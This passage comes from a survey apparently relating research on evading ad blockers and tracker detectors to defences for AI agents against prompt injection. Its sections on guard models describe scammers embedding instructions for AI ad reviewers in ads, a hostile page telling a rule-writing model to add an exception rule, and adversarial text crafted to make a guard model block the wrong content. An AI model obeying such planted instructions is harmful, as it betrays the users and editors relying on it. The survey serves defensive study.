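The 93.5% is probably too high because the study missed requests on many domains. On 223 domains, publishers used a commercial tool that encodes the whole request, which removes the usual markers. The study's detector recognised only seven of these domains, so the calculation left out nearly all of them. If EasyPrivacy also missed the requests on the undetected domains, the number of domains where it blocked nothing would rise from 166 to 382. The 26 rules the editors have since added mostly cover common subdomain names and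 paths, so they don't help with encoded requests or unusual paths.

In the study of first-party tracking by Böttger and colleagues, the final test used 8,684 addresses of tracking scripts, after the researchers had removed every address that EasyList or EasyPrivacy would catch. The two lists therefore flagged none of them, while new rules that the researchers had derived from their data caught 63%. The fair figure is the 27.5% in the last section, which covers all the script addresses.

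About 92% of the requests for these scripts still went to other companies' servers, where an ordinary network rule could block them, so scripts moving to the site's own domain isn't the main reason for that low figure. Some of the gaps may be deliberate, since an editor might reasonably leave a script alone if blocking it would break the page. In a sample of the cookies checked by hand, a third could track people but also had other uses, such as keeping out bots.

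Server-side tracking is the clearest limit on filter lists, because nothing in the browser can stop data from going further once it has reached the publisher's server. Attacks on agents are harder to hide, because a prompt injection has to be in the material the agent reads, where a defence always has some chance to inspect it. Advertisers' tricks with domains, labels and trusted addresses apply much more directly to attacks on agents.

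## How do learned ad blockers decide, and how are they fooled?

An advertiser can defeat many filter-list rules by changing a name or an address, because those rules match little else. A learned detector uses many properties of an ad, so it might still recognise one that has moved to a new domain. Researchers have tried two main designs, which classify requests by what caused them or pictures by how they look. Both agreed closely with filter lists in ordinary tests but did badly against attackers who knew how they worked. One even failed against the borrowed subdomains that trackers use to get past lists.

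### AdGraph: classifying a request by its cause

AdGraph is a modified version of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built. While a page loads, it builds a graph made of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). According to *AdGraph*, the nodes represent page elements, scripts, network requests and, in a single node, the part of the browser that reads the page's HTML. The edges record which element sits inside which, which script created or changed an element, and which element or script made a request.

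Suppose a script on the invented newspaper's page inserts the car dealer's banner. AdGraph adds an edge from the script to the new image element and another from that element to the request for the image, but a network rule uses neither edge.

The system then calculates 64 features for each request. Some describe its place in the graph, such as how many connections the element has and whether a script inserted it. Others describe the request itself, such as how long its address is, whether it contains a word like "banner", and whether it leads to another company's domain. A random forest, a set of 100 decision trees that vote, uses these features to classify the request before the browser sends it.

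To train the model, the researchers tried to load the home pages of the 10,000 most popular sites and collected 540,341 addresses from the 8,998 that loaded. They labelled an address as an ad or tracker if any of their eight filter lists would block it.

On addresses held back from training, AdGraph agreed with the lists 95.33% of the time. The lists blocked only 19% of these addresses, so a detector that blocked nothing would have agreed with them 81% of the time. The results for blocked addresses are more informative. AdGraph caught 86.6% of the addresses the lists blocked, and 10.9% of the addresses it blocked were not on any list.

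The lists were right more often than AdGraph in these disagreements, but some were the lists' mistakes. The researchers inspected 282 images that only AdGraph had flagged and found that 132 were ads or trackers, such as a one-pixel image on cbs.com with a tracking identifier in its address. A model trained on a list can therefore find things the list missed. AdGraph did worse on scripts. Of 100 that only AdGraph flagged, 11 were mainly for ads or tracking, 22 mixed such code with useful functions, and 63 were false positives. The lists were correct to block 180 of 300 images and 55 of 100 scripts that AdGraph let through.

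AdGraph also added little overhead. It loaded pages faster than ordinary Chromium on 42% of sites, because the browser didn't have to fetch the blocked material, and faster than Adblock Plus on 78%. Two people tried it on 110 sites and found serious breakage on 5.9%, compared with 6.4% for Adblock Plus with the same eight lists. When minor problems and crashes are included, Adblock Plus did better, with problems on 11.4% of sites compared with 15.0% for AdGraph.

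The main practical obstacle to using AdGraph is that it must be built into the browser. When the researchers imitated it using only what an ordinary extension can do, coverage fell by 16%, because an extension cannot reliably trace which script did what.

### Percival and Sentinel: classifying by appearance

Regulators in the US and elsewhere require ads to be recognisable to people, so an ad's appearance should be harder to disguise than its code. *PERCIVAL* (Din, Tigas and colleagues, 2019) puts a small neural network into the part of the browser that handles images. The network checks each picture after the browser turns the file into pixels but before the user sees it. If it classifies the picture as an ad, the browser clears the pixels. As with a cosmetic rule, the browser has already downloaded the picture by then.

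Percival's training also started from EasyList. A crawler took screenshots of page elements on 1,000 popular sites and used the list's rules to label them. Many were duplicates or blank, and only 2,003 ads were left after cleaning. The researchers trained a first network on these and used it to label pictures from a new crawl. They repeated this for eight rounds over four months, retraining each time, and ended up with 63,000 pictures, half of them ads. This was efficient, but a mistake by an early version could become a training label for the next.

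Percival matched EasyList's labels on 96.76% of 6,930 images from news sites. It did worse on Facebook, where it caught 70% of 354 ads and wrongly blocked 68 of 1,830 other items over 35 days of ordinary browsing on two accounts. It caught all the ads in the right-hand column but missed many of those among ordinary posts.

Percival's false positives suggest that it had learned what commercial pictures look like. On Facebook, they included a post from a page run by the computer maker Dell. In a test on Google's image search, Percival blocked 12 of the first 100 results for "Obama" and 76 of the first 100 for "iPhone". Looking commercial is a good clue that a picture is an ad, but it doesn't show whether anyone paid for the picture to appear.

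Percival may be more useful where regional filter lists have few rules. It caught about 90% of the ads in French and Spanish samples, although the researchers had not trained it on those languages. In Korean it caught 92%, but almost half of the images it flagged were not ads.

The network is 1.76 megabytes and takes about 11 milliseconds per image. It added 178 milliseconds to the median page in Chromium and 282 in Brave. In a small test, checking images while the browser displayed them removed nearly all of the delay, but a user might then see an ad before it disappeared. For an agent, that would be the same problem as checking rare rules late.

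Adblock Plus's Sentinel project worked from a screenshot of the whole page. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) describes it as an object detector, a model that draws boxes around the things it recognises. Adblock Plus trained it on Facebook screenshots and used filter lists to mark the ads. Facebook could not evade Sentinel by randomising the labels in its page code, because Sentinel didn't use that code. But the model was larger than 200 megabytes, which Din and colleagues considered too big for phones or desktop computers.

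### Why a borrowed subdomain fooled AdGraph

Siby, Iqbal and colleagues (2021), two of whom had helped build AdGraph, tested in *WEBGRAPH* how well it resists an advertiser that tries to evade it. They rebuilt it for Firefox, trained it on 10,000 sites with the same filter lists as the original, and got 92.33% accuracy.

They then took the role of an advertiser that can change the addresses of its own files but not the training data. When they made random changes to the domain names and to the data at the end of the addresses, 8.72% of 691,602 attempts got through. When they assumed that the site had lent the advertiser a subdomain, as in CNAME cloaking, the success rate rose to 96.62%, and every ad and tracker got through on about half of the pages.

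The three most useful features all described the address: its length, whether its domain was a subdomain of the site, and whether that domain belonged to another company. In the original AdGraph data, more than 90% of ads came from other companies' domains, so such a domain was a good clue until an advertiser chose to change it. An advertiser could change the length without help but needed the site's help to change the other two features.

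As the original paper argued, some features are easier to manipulate than others, and an advertiser can change the length of an address more easily than it can move an ad to the site's own domain. But the move takes only one new entry in the site's domain records, and many popular sites had already added one for a tracker.

AdGraph was trained on the lists' decisions and came to rely on much the same evidence as they do, although its graph was meant to make it harder to evade than a list.

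### WebGraph: following the identifiers

Siby and colleagues' own detector, WebGraph, leaves out the features that describe the request itself. Instead, it uses features that capture how tracking companies store an identifier in the browser and share it with one another, a practice they find hard to give up.

Suppose adnet.example has stored the value "reader71" in a cookie. Its script requests an invisible image from a second company and includes "reader71" in the image's address. The second company receives its own cookie with the same request, so it can match its identifier for this reader with adnet.example's. WebGraph adds a node for each stored value and an edge wherever that value appears in a request. In the researchers' data, ads and trackers received a cookie value in this way 589,218 times, compared with 89,564 times for everything else.

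| Detector | Accuracy | Evasion with a borrowed subdomain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuilt AdGraph, all features | 92.33% | 96.62% |
| Rebuilt AdGraph, without features of the request itself | 80.22% | not reported |
| WebGraph, all features | 94.32% | not reported |
| WebGraph, without features of the request itself | 86.93% | 8.34% |

Some evasion remained because some identifiers travel in the part of the address that the attack scrambles. The improvement is large, but WebGraph made errors on 13% of requests, compared with 8% for the rebuilt AdGraph, and about a fifth of the requests it flagged were harmless according to the filter lists. Blocking those requests in a browser would probably break many pages. WebGraph is meant for maintaining filter lists offline, where speed matters less, and calculating the features alone took about 15 seconds per site.

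The low evasion rate also depends on several assumptions. WebGraph can follow an identifier only if the tracker keeps it in a cookie or the browser's local storage and passes it on in plain form or one of a few common encodings. Some trackers store nothing and instead recognise a device by its settings, a method called fingerprinting, which the researchers say they would have to extend WebGraph to detect. Following every flow of information could slow the browser by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

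Another assumption is that a site will let a tracker use one of its subdomains but won't pass the tracker's traffic through its own server, because the two companies don't trust each other enough. This is much less safe to assume now that server-side tracking has spread.

Siby and colleagues also tried a stronger attack, in which a tracker could query WebGraph as often as it liked. The tracker added elements to the page or rerouted its requests, and kept the changes that worked best. On 100 pages of small or moderate size, it got an average of 52% of its files past WebGraph. The changes sometimes also made WebGraph block harmless parts of the page. The tracker got all its files through without this side effect on only 13 pages.

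The researchers regard this attacker as unrealistic, partly because many pages change every time they load, so edits that fool the blocker may soon stop working. That is a good argument about an ad network that serves thousands of busy sites, but a weaker one about someone who controls a single page and can keep it the same.

WebGraph's features would be little use against prompt injection, since an injected sentence in a comment does not have to store or share an identifier. Its general approach is more promising, because it looks for something the attacker cannot do without and gives less weight to things that are easy to change.

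### Altered pictures

Appearance also turned out to be easy to manipulate. An adversarial example is an input changed, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate how changing each pixel would affect the model's score, adjust the pixels slightly towards the wrong classification, and repeat until the classification flips.

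Tramèr and colleagues did this to seven visual classifiers:

- Three looked for AdChoices, a small logo that many ad networks put on their ads, in individual images.
- One looked for the same logo in frames, the sections of a page that often hold ads from elsewhere.
- Two, including Percival's network, classified pictures as ads or not.
- One looked for ads in screenshots of whole pages. Sentinel had not been released, so the researchers trained their own version on news sites.

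They report a success rate of 100% against all seven, except that the rate for an ad network's attack on the whole-page detector is 95% in the paper's results table and 100% in its text. The samples were small, with data from ten news sites and only 30 ads in the page screenshots, so the true rates could be somewhat lower, but they would have to be much lower to change the conclusion.

The attack on the whole-page detector was the hardest to design, because a publisher controls its own page but doesn't know which ads will appear there. The researchers created a single, almost transparent pattern that a publisher could lay over any page. It hid all the ads from the detector in 20 screenshots from sites they had not used to create it, so an attacker could reuse the same pattern on many pages.

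They also made the detectors block things that were not ads. One such element, a footer, triggered the whole-page detector on 19 of 20 pages. A publisher could use an element like this as bait, as numerama.com did with its ads.js file. The researchers also got audio ads past AdblockRadio, a program that detects ads in radio streams, by adding almost inaudible noise.

### How one user's picture can remove another user's post

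In the most worrying demonstration, a Facebook user called Jerry posts an altered picture next to an ordinary post by another user, Tom. The Sentinel-like detector then draws its box around Tom's post, and the ad blocker hides it.

Facebook doesn't let Jerry remove Tom's posts, but he can get an ad blocker to do it because the blocker can change anything on the page. This works because the detector uses the entire screenshot to decide where each box goes, so pixels in one place can affect the result in another. Tramèr and colleagues consider this an inherent weakness of using object detectors on web pages.

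Din and colleagues reply that Percival does not have this weakness, because it classifies each picture separately. This seems right and is consistent with the demonstration, which used the Sentinel-like model. A detector that considers the whole page has more context, but it lets anyone who contributes to the page influence how it treats other people's material. A guard model that reads a page as one long text may have the same problem, for instance if a commenter words a remark so that the model blocks the article above it.

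An attacker gains more by triggering a defence that can do more on a user's behalf. Another blocker, Ad-Highlighter, checked whether a link marked "Sponsored" really belonged to an ad by simulating a click and following the link. Anyone who could post a link with that label could therefore try to make other people's browsers visit an address the poster chose, which is worse than hiding a post. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on Facebook with a harmless page, and it failed only because Ad-Highlighter could not follow Facebook's redirects.

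### Why the blocker faces the worst conditions

Tramèr and colleagues argue that these failures come from the conditions an ad blocker works under, and that better engineering alone is unlikely to fix them. The blocker runs on the user's computer, so an advertiser can download it and study the model. The advertiser can then test changes to an ad offline for as long as necessary and publish the ad only once it gets past the blocker. The blocker has to classify that ad the first time it appears, on an ordinary laptop, before the user notices a delay.

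They compare this with CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots. CAPTCHA designers also try to create images that a model will misread, but unlike someone attacking an ad blocker, they don't have a copy of the model.

Even if a blocker could detect that a picture had been tampered with, it would still have to decide whether to block it, and attackers can exploit a mistake either way. Letting the picture through may show an ad, and blocking it may break the page or reveal to the publisher that the visitor uses a blocker.

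Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that several detectors would be safer than one, since some logos they altered to fool one classifier also fooled a second. They add that a blocker with both a filter list and a visual model inherits the weaknesses of both. This seems right only for false positives, because an attacker can trigger whichever part is easier to fool. If either part can block an ad on its own, the ad has to get past both, which is harder unless the same trick works on both.

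Din and colleagues think frequent retraining would help. Percival's network is small enough that they could retrain it in nine minutes and send users new versions often. A new network they trained on their existing data classified all of Tramèr and colleagues' altered images correctly.

This shows that an old attack can stop working, but it doesn't show that the new network was any harder to attack. The old images may have failed because the new network also had a different architecture. An advertiser could download the new network and create new attacks against it, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that retraining takes far more resources than doing so. Din and colleagues accept that some attacks might work on many models, but they expect frequent updates to make evasion require more resources. That is a reasonable hope, but developers would have to keep responding to new evasions, as list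 editors already do with sites like reuters.com.

Attackers can also target a learned ad blocker during training. Sentinel's developers collected screenshots from volunteers, and an attacker could have contributed pictures designed to teach the model a blind spot. Someone could propose a harmful rule to EasyList too, but an editor can read the rule before accepting it. It is much harder to tell what a model will learn from a picture.

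### Does it help to keep the model on a server?

These arguments concern models that run on the user's own device. A company that keeps its model on a server can prevent attackers from downloading it, use a larger model than a laptop could run, update it for everyone at once, and watch for accounts that submit many slightly different versions of the same page. Tramèr and colleagues mention that some defences had shown promise against attackers who can only send queries, but set them aside because an ad blocker's model is public. Those defences might be useful on a server. However, using a server adds some delay and requires the user to send the contents of pages to the company.

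An attacker can still use the product like any other customer and see what it blocks. *A4* (2020) reports the closest test of this. The attacker could not look inside a rebuilt version of AdGraph, but could submit requests and see how it classified them, and also knew the training data and features.

With this knowledge, the researchers trained a substitute model, which agreed with the target 91% of the time. They worked out changes that fooled the substitute and tried them on the target. If a change failed, they revised it and tried again. Of 1,430 ad requests from popular sites, 857 (about 60%) got through. With only one round of changes, the rate was 33%.

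More than 90% of the successful attempts took five rounds or fewer, so a limit on repeated attempts would have to be very strict to stop them. But the substitute had learned from the target's decisions on about 526,000 requests. A company would have a good chance of noticing that many queries, or could refuse to answer them.

The 60% figure is probably too high for real websites. The attack lengthened addresses by about 21,000 characters on average, and many web servers reject addresses that long unless their operators change the settings. *A4* assumes that ad companies would cooperate to recover lost revenue. An attacker who only posts material on someone else's site could not count on that cooperation.

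Neither this attack nor the query-based attack on WebGraph, which succeeded 52% of the time, involved a large model. A large model may be harder to imitate, and a company can keep its training data secret. But an attacker can often see whether an attack on an agent worked, for example because the agent visits an address the attacker controls. Keeping a model on a server probably makes attacks slower and easier to notice, which weakens the argument about the worst conditions but doesn't refute it. A later section covers adaptive attacks on guard models, which are a more direct test.

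### Ads inside a chatbot's answers

An ad that a chatbot includes in its answer has no logo and no web address or page element of its own, so a detector can only use the wording. It therefore resembles prompt injection more closely than a banner ad does.

In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) studied such ads in answers from chatbots that search for documents before writing, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They trained seven detectors on an existing collection of answers from services such as Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot. Its creators had used language models to insert ads into about a third of the answers.

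The test set contained 1,904 answers with ads. To imitate advertisers trying to avoid detection, the researchers had the ads rewritten in four styles. An overt ad praises the product openly, whereas a covert one might mention it as one of several options. Either kind can appeal to reason, with facts such as price, or to emotion. The researchers also switched to newer language models, including GPT-5 mini and Llama 4, to write the ads, but kept the products and the surrounding answers the same.

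The table gives the share of ads that each detector caught:

| Detector | Original ads | Original instructions, newer writing models | Covert, factual ads by newer models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModernBERT, word by word | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| BERT, word by word | 98.3% | 97.9% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT, sentence pairs | 97.7% | 96.2% | 80.8% |
| MiniLM, sentence pairs | 93.8% | 87.1% | 62.7% |
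| MPNet, sentence pairs | 92.6% | 89.7% | 59.2% |
| Random forest | 91.4% | 72.1% | 43.0% |
| Support-vector machine | 81.2% | 70.3% | 50.8% |

The best detector, a version of the neural language model ModernBERT that labels each word using the whole answer as context, was barely affected. Even on its worst test set, it missed only 22 of the 1,904 ads. The random forest, which classifies a sentence only by the words it contains, went from catching nine ads in ten to catching fewer than half. Changing the model that wrote the ads, while keeping the instructions the same, was enough to cause much of this drop. A detector this simple could therefore become less reliable even if nobody tries to evade it.

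All five neural detectors did better on overt, emotional ads from the older models than on the ads in the original test set, probably because emotional advertising needs conspicuous words. Covert ads were harder to detect than overt ones in all 28 comparisons, and the difference was significant in 26.

These results are encouraging for learned detectors, but the test was much easier than the attacks on Percival and AdGraph. The researchers chose the new styles in advance and did not keep revising individual ads until ModernBERT failed to detect them, as a determined advertiser could. In both the training data and the tests, a language model had inserted every ad into a finished answer, so the detectors may partly have learned to spot insertions. Heineking and colleagues note that they have not yet tested answers in which advertisers influence the writing from the start.

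Removing an ad is also harder than noticing one. When ModernBERT had to mark exactly which words named the product, which named the advertiser and which made up the rest of the ad, it scored 0.80 on the original ads and 0.69 on covert, factual ads written by newer models. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses words it should mark or marks words it shouldn't. A blocker that relied on these marks would often delete part of the real answer or leave part of the ad behind.

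## Why did ad blocking keep its lists, and how do models now help to write them?

No learned ad blocker, including AdGraph and Percival, was widely used by October 2025, when Topciu reviewed the attempts. Ad blockers still rely on lists, which developers now maintain with help from models. A model can write a rule, judge an element that a rule has selected, or check whether a new rule breaks pages.

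### Why lists survived

Topciu, who leads the browser-extension team at the ad-blocker company AdGuard, gives four reasons why lists have survived: they are mature and very effective, volunteers maintain them for free, good training data is expensive, and attackers can fool specialised models. General-purpose language models have weakened some of these reasons much more than others.

Of the reasons to keep lists, the need for training data has weakened the most. In 2021, eyeo presented Project Moonshot, a model that ran inside a browser extension and hid ads based on the structure of the page. It worked, but it needed constant retraining and was hard to deploy. Topciu took a few hours to build a prototype that hides political posts on X by sending each post to a language model and asking whether it is about politics. He thinks this would have taken months with earlier methods. Developers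 still need labelled examples to measure how often such a model is wrong.

Lists are still hard to beat, mainly because they are fast. Brave's blocker checked an address against a full list in about a quarter of a millisecond, and a model that answers in half a second takes about 2,000 times as long. A language model could probably recognise some ads that no general rule catches, such as the newspaper's paid article about a diet pill. But a page has thousands of elements, so Topciu concludes that blockers still need lists to decide which ones a model should look at.

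Free labour only partly explains why ad blocking kept its lists, since companies contribute staff too. Ryan Brown, a prominent EasyList maintainer, works at Brave, according to AdGuard's *Ad-Filtering Dev Summit 2025 Recap* (2025), which covers an annual conference for ad-blocker developers. The bigger advantage of lists is that a rule requires almost no extra resources when another million people use it, whereas a language model uses computing power for every check.

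Advertisers evade rules as well as learned models, so evasion alone can't explain the preference for lists. A developer can now correct a language model's mistake by rewording its instructions, which is much quicker than retraining an image classifier. But an advertiser can also put instructions to the model in the ad, as the scammers selling "military glasses" did with AI ad reviewers.

*AutoFR* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2023), which shares three authors with the CV-INSPECTOR study, reports somewhat different reasons from people who work on ad blocking. They doubted that learned detectors were fast, reliable or explainable enough. The worry about speed seems overstated for AdGraph, which loaded most pages faster than Adblock Plus did. The worry about explanation is more convincing, because an editor can read a faulty rule, see what it matches and delete it, but can't fix a neural network's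 wrong decision by deleting a line.

### AutoFR: learning rules by trial and error

EasyList's editors write a rule for a site by picking a suspicious request, blocking it, and checking whether the ad is gone and the page still works. AutoFR automates this for network rules that apply to one site. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. It doesn't use a language model or learn from an existing filter list.

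The program works as follows:

1. It loads the site ten times without any rules and averages the number of visible ads, other images and pieces of text.
2. It turns each request into three candidate rules, which block the whole domain, one subdomain, or one path on that subdomain.
3. It applies a candidate, starting with the broad ones, and counts again.
4. It gives the candidate a reward based on the ads removed and the damage to the page.
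5. It repeats this about 100 times per candidate and keeps the rules with good average rewards. If a rule removed ads but damaged the page too much, it tries narrower versions.

AutoFR measures breakage as the average of the proportional change in images and the proportional change in text. A rule that removes no ads gets a reward of −1. One that removes some ads but causes more than 10% breakage gets 0. Otherwise, the reward is the share of ads removed. An editor can change the 10% limit.

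Suppose the invented newspaper's page has four ads, 20 other images and some text. Blocking all of adnet.example removes the four ads but also eight of the other images. That changes 40% of the other images and none of the text, so breakage, the average of the two, is 20%, and the reward is 0. AutoFR then tries blocking only ads.adnet.example, which removes three ads and one other image. Breakage falls to 2.5%, and the reward rises to 0.75.

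Ads vary between visits, so a single trial can be misleading. To choose which candidate rule to try next, AutoFR picks the one with the highest Q + 1.4 × √(log N / n), where Q is the candidate's average reward so far, N is the total number of trials and n is the number for that candidate. The second term is large for a candidate with few trials. AutoFR therefore uses most trials on promising rules but doesn't abandon a rule after one unlucky result.

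On live pages, 1,000 trials would take about 13 hours for one site, because a visit took 47 seconds on average. Le and colleagues instead recorded the ten initial visits with AdGraph's modified browser, using its graph of the page but not its classifier. The program can then follow the graph's arrows to find what would disappear if a rule blocked a given request. This cut the time to between 1.6 and 9 minutes per site. The range probably depends on whether the ten recordings run at once, because each takes about 49 seconds.

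The researchers ran AutoFR on the 5,000 most popular sites and got 361 different rules, covering 933 sites. They compared these with EasyList's network rules on live pages. The shares of ads blocked in the table include only sites where breakage stayed within 10%.

| Test | AutoFR | EasyList |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ads blocked on the original sites | 86% | 87% |
| Original sites with at least 95% of ads blocked and at most 5% breakage | 74% | 79% |
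| Ads blocked on the original sites six months later | 78% | not reported |
| Ads blocked on the next 5,000 most popular sites | 80% | 86% |

The near tie in the first row slightly overstates AutoFR's performance. The comparison left out EasyList's cosmetic rules, and the same program, Ad-Highlighter, counted the ads both while AutoFR learned and in the final test. Ad-Highlighter recognises only ads with a logo such as AdChoices, so neither AutoFR nor EasyList was penalised for missing an ad without one. This limitation accounted for 28% of the domains that EasyList blocked and AutoFR did not. Still, when the researchers manually inspected 272 of the sites, AutoFR's rules removed all the ads without breaking anything on 85% of them. The researchers found breakage that the automated test had missed, such as a page that no longer scrolled, on only seven sites.

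The rules also lasted fairly well. The researchers judged that only 6% of the sites needed a new run after six months, and a run takes minutes. The decline looks worse when measured by the share of ads blocked, which fell from 86% to 78%.

AutoFR found some rules that a person would have struggled to find, including many for addresses that looked like random characters. But a rule that is safe on one site can be harmful on another. For one site, AutoFR blocked all of cloudfront.net, a service that hosts files for many companies. EasyList has 15 narrower rules for individual cloudfront.net subdomains. To create a general list, Le and colleagues kept only rules that AutoFR had found on at least three sites, which gave the 80% in the last row.

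Advertisers can evade AutoFR's rules by changing addresses, as they do with EasyList's. They can also interfere with the learning, for example by splitting the AdChoices logo into smaller images so that Ad-Highlighter doesn't count the ad and AutoFR measures no benefit from blocking it.

### Finding rules in tracking data

Böttger and colleagues used a simpler method to write rules for the tracking scripts that EasyList and EasyPrivacy had missed. They looked at the parameter names in the scripts' addresses, such as "cid", which label the data after the question mark.

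They took the 161 most common parameter names and searched for combinations of up to three that were at least ten times as frequent in tracking addresses as in others. This gave 181 rules, one of which matches any address with parameters named "if", "r" and "v", in any order.

The rules caught 63% of the missed addresses in the final test. If they did as well on all the missed addresses, combined coverage would rise from 27.5% to about 73%. That is a large gain from so few rules, but the test addresses came from the same crawl, and new sites might be harder. A tracker can also escape the rules by renaming its parameters.

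The rules wrongly matched 3% of an equally large sample of other addresses. This could be a serious problem, because one page may make hundreds of harmless requests. The researchers compared screenshots of popular home pages with and without the rules. Only one of about 1,500 usable pairs showed a broken page, and another 32 showed a request to turn off the blocker. Screenshots can't show whether a button still works, so the rules may have broken more pages.

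### Language models as rule writers

An early use of language models in list maintenance has been finding cookie notices, the pop-ups that ask visitors to accept cookies. Brave has blocked most of these notices since autumn 2022 (Jud, 2025, *Brave blocks cookie banners using AI*), but this sometimes damaged the page. According to Brave's *Cookiecrumbler*, list maintainers had relied on a few general rules to save work, and these rules often broke pages. Brave now uses open-source language models to find the notices on individual sites, including sites in other languages, so that narrower rules can replace the general ones.

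This is a good use of a model because it removes a reason to write broad rules, which also caused much of EasyList's breakage. AdGuard reports from the 2025 conference that DuckDuckGo has also moved from manual rules to an AI-driven system for cookie notices. At the same conference, Brown presented a tool to automate changes to EasyList.

The most relevant direct comparison between model-written and human-written rules comes from email security. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) tested a language-model system called ADÉ against rules written by people at Sublime Security. ADÉ's rules caught fewer malicious emails but raised far fewer false alarms, and the two sets were about equally brittle. According to the paper, the comparison is uneven because ADÉ worked from a single email while the human writers had large collections. But a list editor responding to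 one user's report is in much the same position as ADÉ, so model-written rules for such lists may also be narrow, with few false positives.

*RuleAutoPilot* (2026) applies the idea to network security. Its system writes rules for the intrusion detector Suricata from recordings of malware traffic. The paper compares an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with Claude Opus 5, and also varies the program around the model. If that program matters more than the model, organisations can run an open model on their own machines and keep sensitive traffic private. Volunteers who maintain lists on small budgets would benefit too.

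A language model that reads hostile pages to write rules can itself encounter prompt injections, such as an instruction to add an exception rule. An editor would have a reasonable chance of noticing such a rule, because it is a short line of text that somebody can read before release.

### Letting a rule select and a model judge

Some cosmetic rules hide elements that contain a given word. Topciu extended these rules with three experimental selectors that match elements by meaning instead. To use one, an editor writes an ordinary rule that selects elements, such as every post in a feed, and adds a description of what to hide.

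`:contains-meaning-embedding` converts the element's text and the description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the blocker hides the element if the two lists are similar enough. This is fast and takes little compute, but somebody has to set the similarity threshold, and the method can work poorly with multiple languages.

`:contains-meaning-prompt` uses a language model to check whether the text fits the description. It needs no threshold and works in many languages, but it is slower and more expensive.

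`:contains-meaning-vision` sends the model a screenshot of the element. This helps with posts that are mostly images, and with sites like Facebook that scramble the "Sponsored" label in the page's code. But Chrome limits how often an extension can take screenshots. The usual screenshot method captures only what is on the screen, and an alternative made the page flicker.

| Selector | Accuracy in Topciu's tests | Delay | Cost |
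| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | 100% with a small model on his own computer, worse with OpenAI's online model | Very short | Free with the local model |
| Prompt | Up to 100% with online models, lower with local ones | Under one second to more than four | Higher than embedding |
| Vision | Very high, even with local models | 10 to 15 seconds | Not stated |

These were one developer's tests of his own prototypes, so a score of 100% means only that no errors turned up in his examples. He also didn't test against advertisers trying to fool the model. The delays date from 2025 and are probably shorter with current models, but the methods are likely to rank the same by speed, since processing a screenshot takes more work than comparing two lists of numbers.

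To cover the delay, the prototypes blur each post and reveal it only if it passes the model's check. The blur may annoy human readers, but it is not a drawback for an AI agent, which already takes seconds over each step, so the method would suit an agent much better. It would also be safe, because the agent would never read an element before the check had finished.

An advertiser can defeat either part of this combination. If the site changes its labels so that the rule no longer selects an ad, the model never examines it. If the rule selects the ad, the advertiser can try to word it so that the model approves it. A broad rule that selects every post is harder to avoid, but it requires a call to the model for every post.

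### Testing what a rule breaks

Better rules are of little use if they stop people from paying or watching a video. *SINBAD* (El Hajj Chehade, Siby and Troncoso, 2024) presents a detector for site breakage that list editors could run before releasing a change.

El Hajj Chehade and colleagues found that reports of breakage took an average of 14 days to resolve for EasyList, 36 for uBlock Origin and 5 for AdGuard. The EasyList figure is much longer than the 2.09 days that Alrizah and colleagues reported for false positives, but the two studies probably measured different things. El Hajj Chehade and colleagues measured the time until a report was closed, and 18% of their EasyList cases needed more than one change. A few extremely slow cases also raised the average, and the standard deviation was 194 days.

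A program can't easily detect breakage, because a missing video ad and a missing news video look the same in the page's code. Some faults also appear only when someone clicks or types, such as a video that loads but won't play. These faults made up 25% of EasyList's reproducible cases, 26% of AdGuard's and 44% of uBlock Origin's.

SINBAD was trained on problems that users had reported and editors had fixed. It visits each affected page once without a list, once with the faulty list and once with the corrected list. On each visit it clicks on or types in the parts of the page that matter most to a visitor. A separate model picks these parts, reducing the elements to try from about 40 per site to two or three.

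The program then compares the visits. Content that disappears with both versions of the list is probably an ad, while content that disappears only with the faulty version is probably something the page needed. SINBAD uses these examples to train a classifier to judge changes on other pages, based on features such as the content's type, its appearance, and the scripts connected to it.

El Hajj Chehade and colleagues report that SINBAD was 20% more accurate than the best earlier detector. It also points to the part of the page that broke, which gives an editor a better idea of what to fix. The earlier detector classified only whole pages. But the model SINBAD uses to pick the important parts of a page is fairly weak, scoring 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even the people who labelled its training data often disagreed about what was important.

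The training data also goes out of date quickly. The researchers collected 7,900 resolved reports from EasyList's forum, but only 170 were usable after they removed those that their program couldn't read or that were too old to reproduce. Their main experiments therefore used 512 AdGuard reports from the previous four months. Topciu's point about the cost of data still applies, because a language model can't recover what a page looked like before it changed.

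A publisher could also try to mislead a breakage detector. Le and colleagues saw two sites load normally and then go blank after detecting that their ads were missing. A breakage detector might report this as breakage caused by the new rule, and a cautious editor might then withdraw the rule.

### Speed, cost and control

| | A model writes the rule | A rule selects, a model judges | A model tests the rule |
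| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When the model runs | Before release, for 1.6 to 9 minutes per site in AutoFR | While someone uses the page, for up to 15 seconds per element | Before release, over several visits to each test page |
| Who bears the cost | The list's editors, once per rule | Every user or their provider, at every new check | The list's editors, once per change |
| What a person can inspect | The finished rule | The selector and the description, but not the model's reasons | The part of the page it flagged |
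| What an attacker must defeat | The published rule, or the program that wrote it | Either the selector or the model | The test, to get a good rule withdrawn |

Editors can combine the first and third methods by having one model draft a rule, another test it, and a person approve it. This keeps the speed and openness of an ordinary list and would shorten repairs once someone has noticed a problem. The combination can't help with a page that nobody has examined, but the second method can if its selector is broad enough to include the new material. The second method is therefore the closest of the three to what an agent needs on an unfamiliar site.

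## How far can fixed rules protect an AI agent?

Rules are fast, need little compute and are easy to inspect, which is largely why ad blockers kept them. A rule can protect an agent by blocking a page based on its address, by removing part of a page before the agent reads it, or by forbidding an action. Address lists miss most new scam sites and are little use against a hostile comment on a legitimate site. Content rules can remove many hidden injections but also remove some useful text. Action limits give the strongest protection, but someone has to write them for each site.

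### How a browser checks an address

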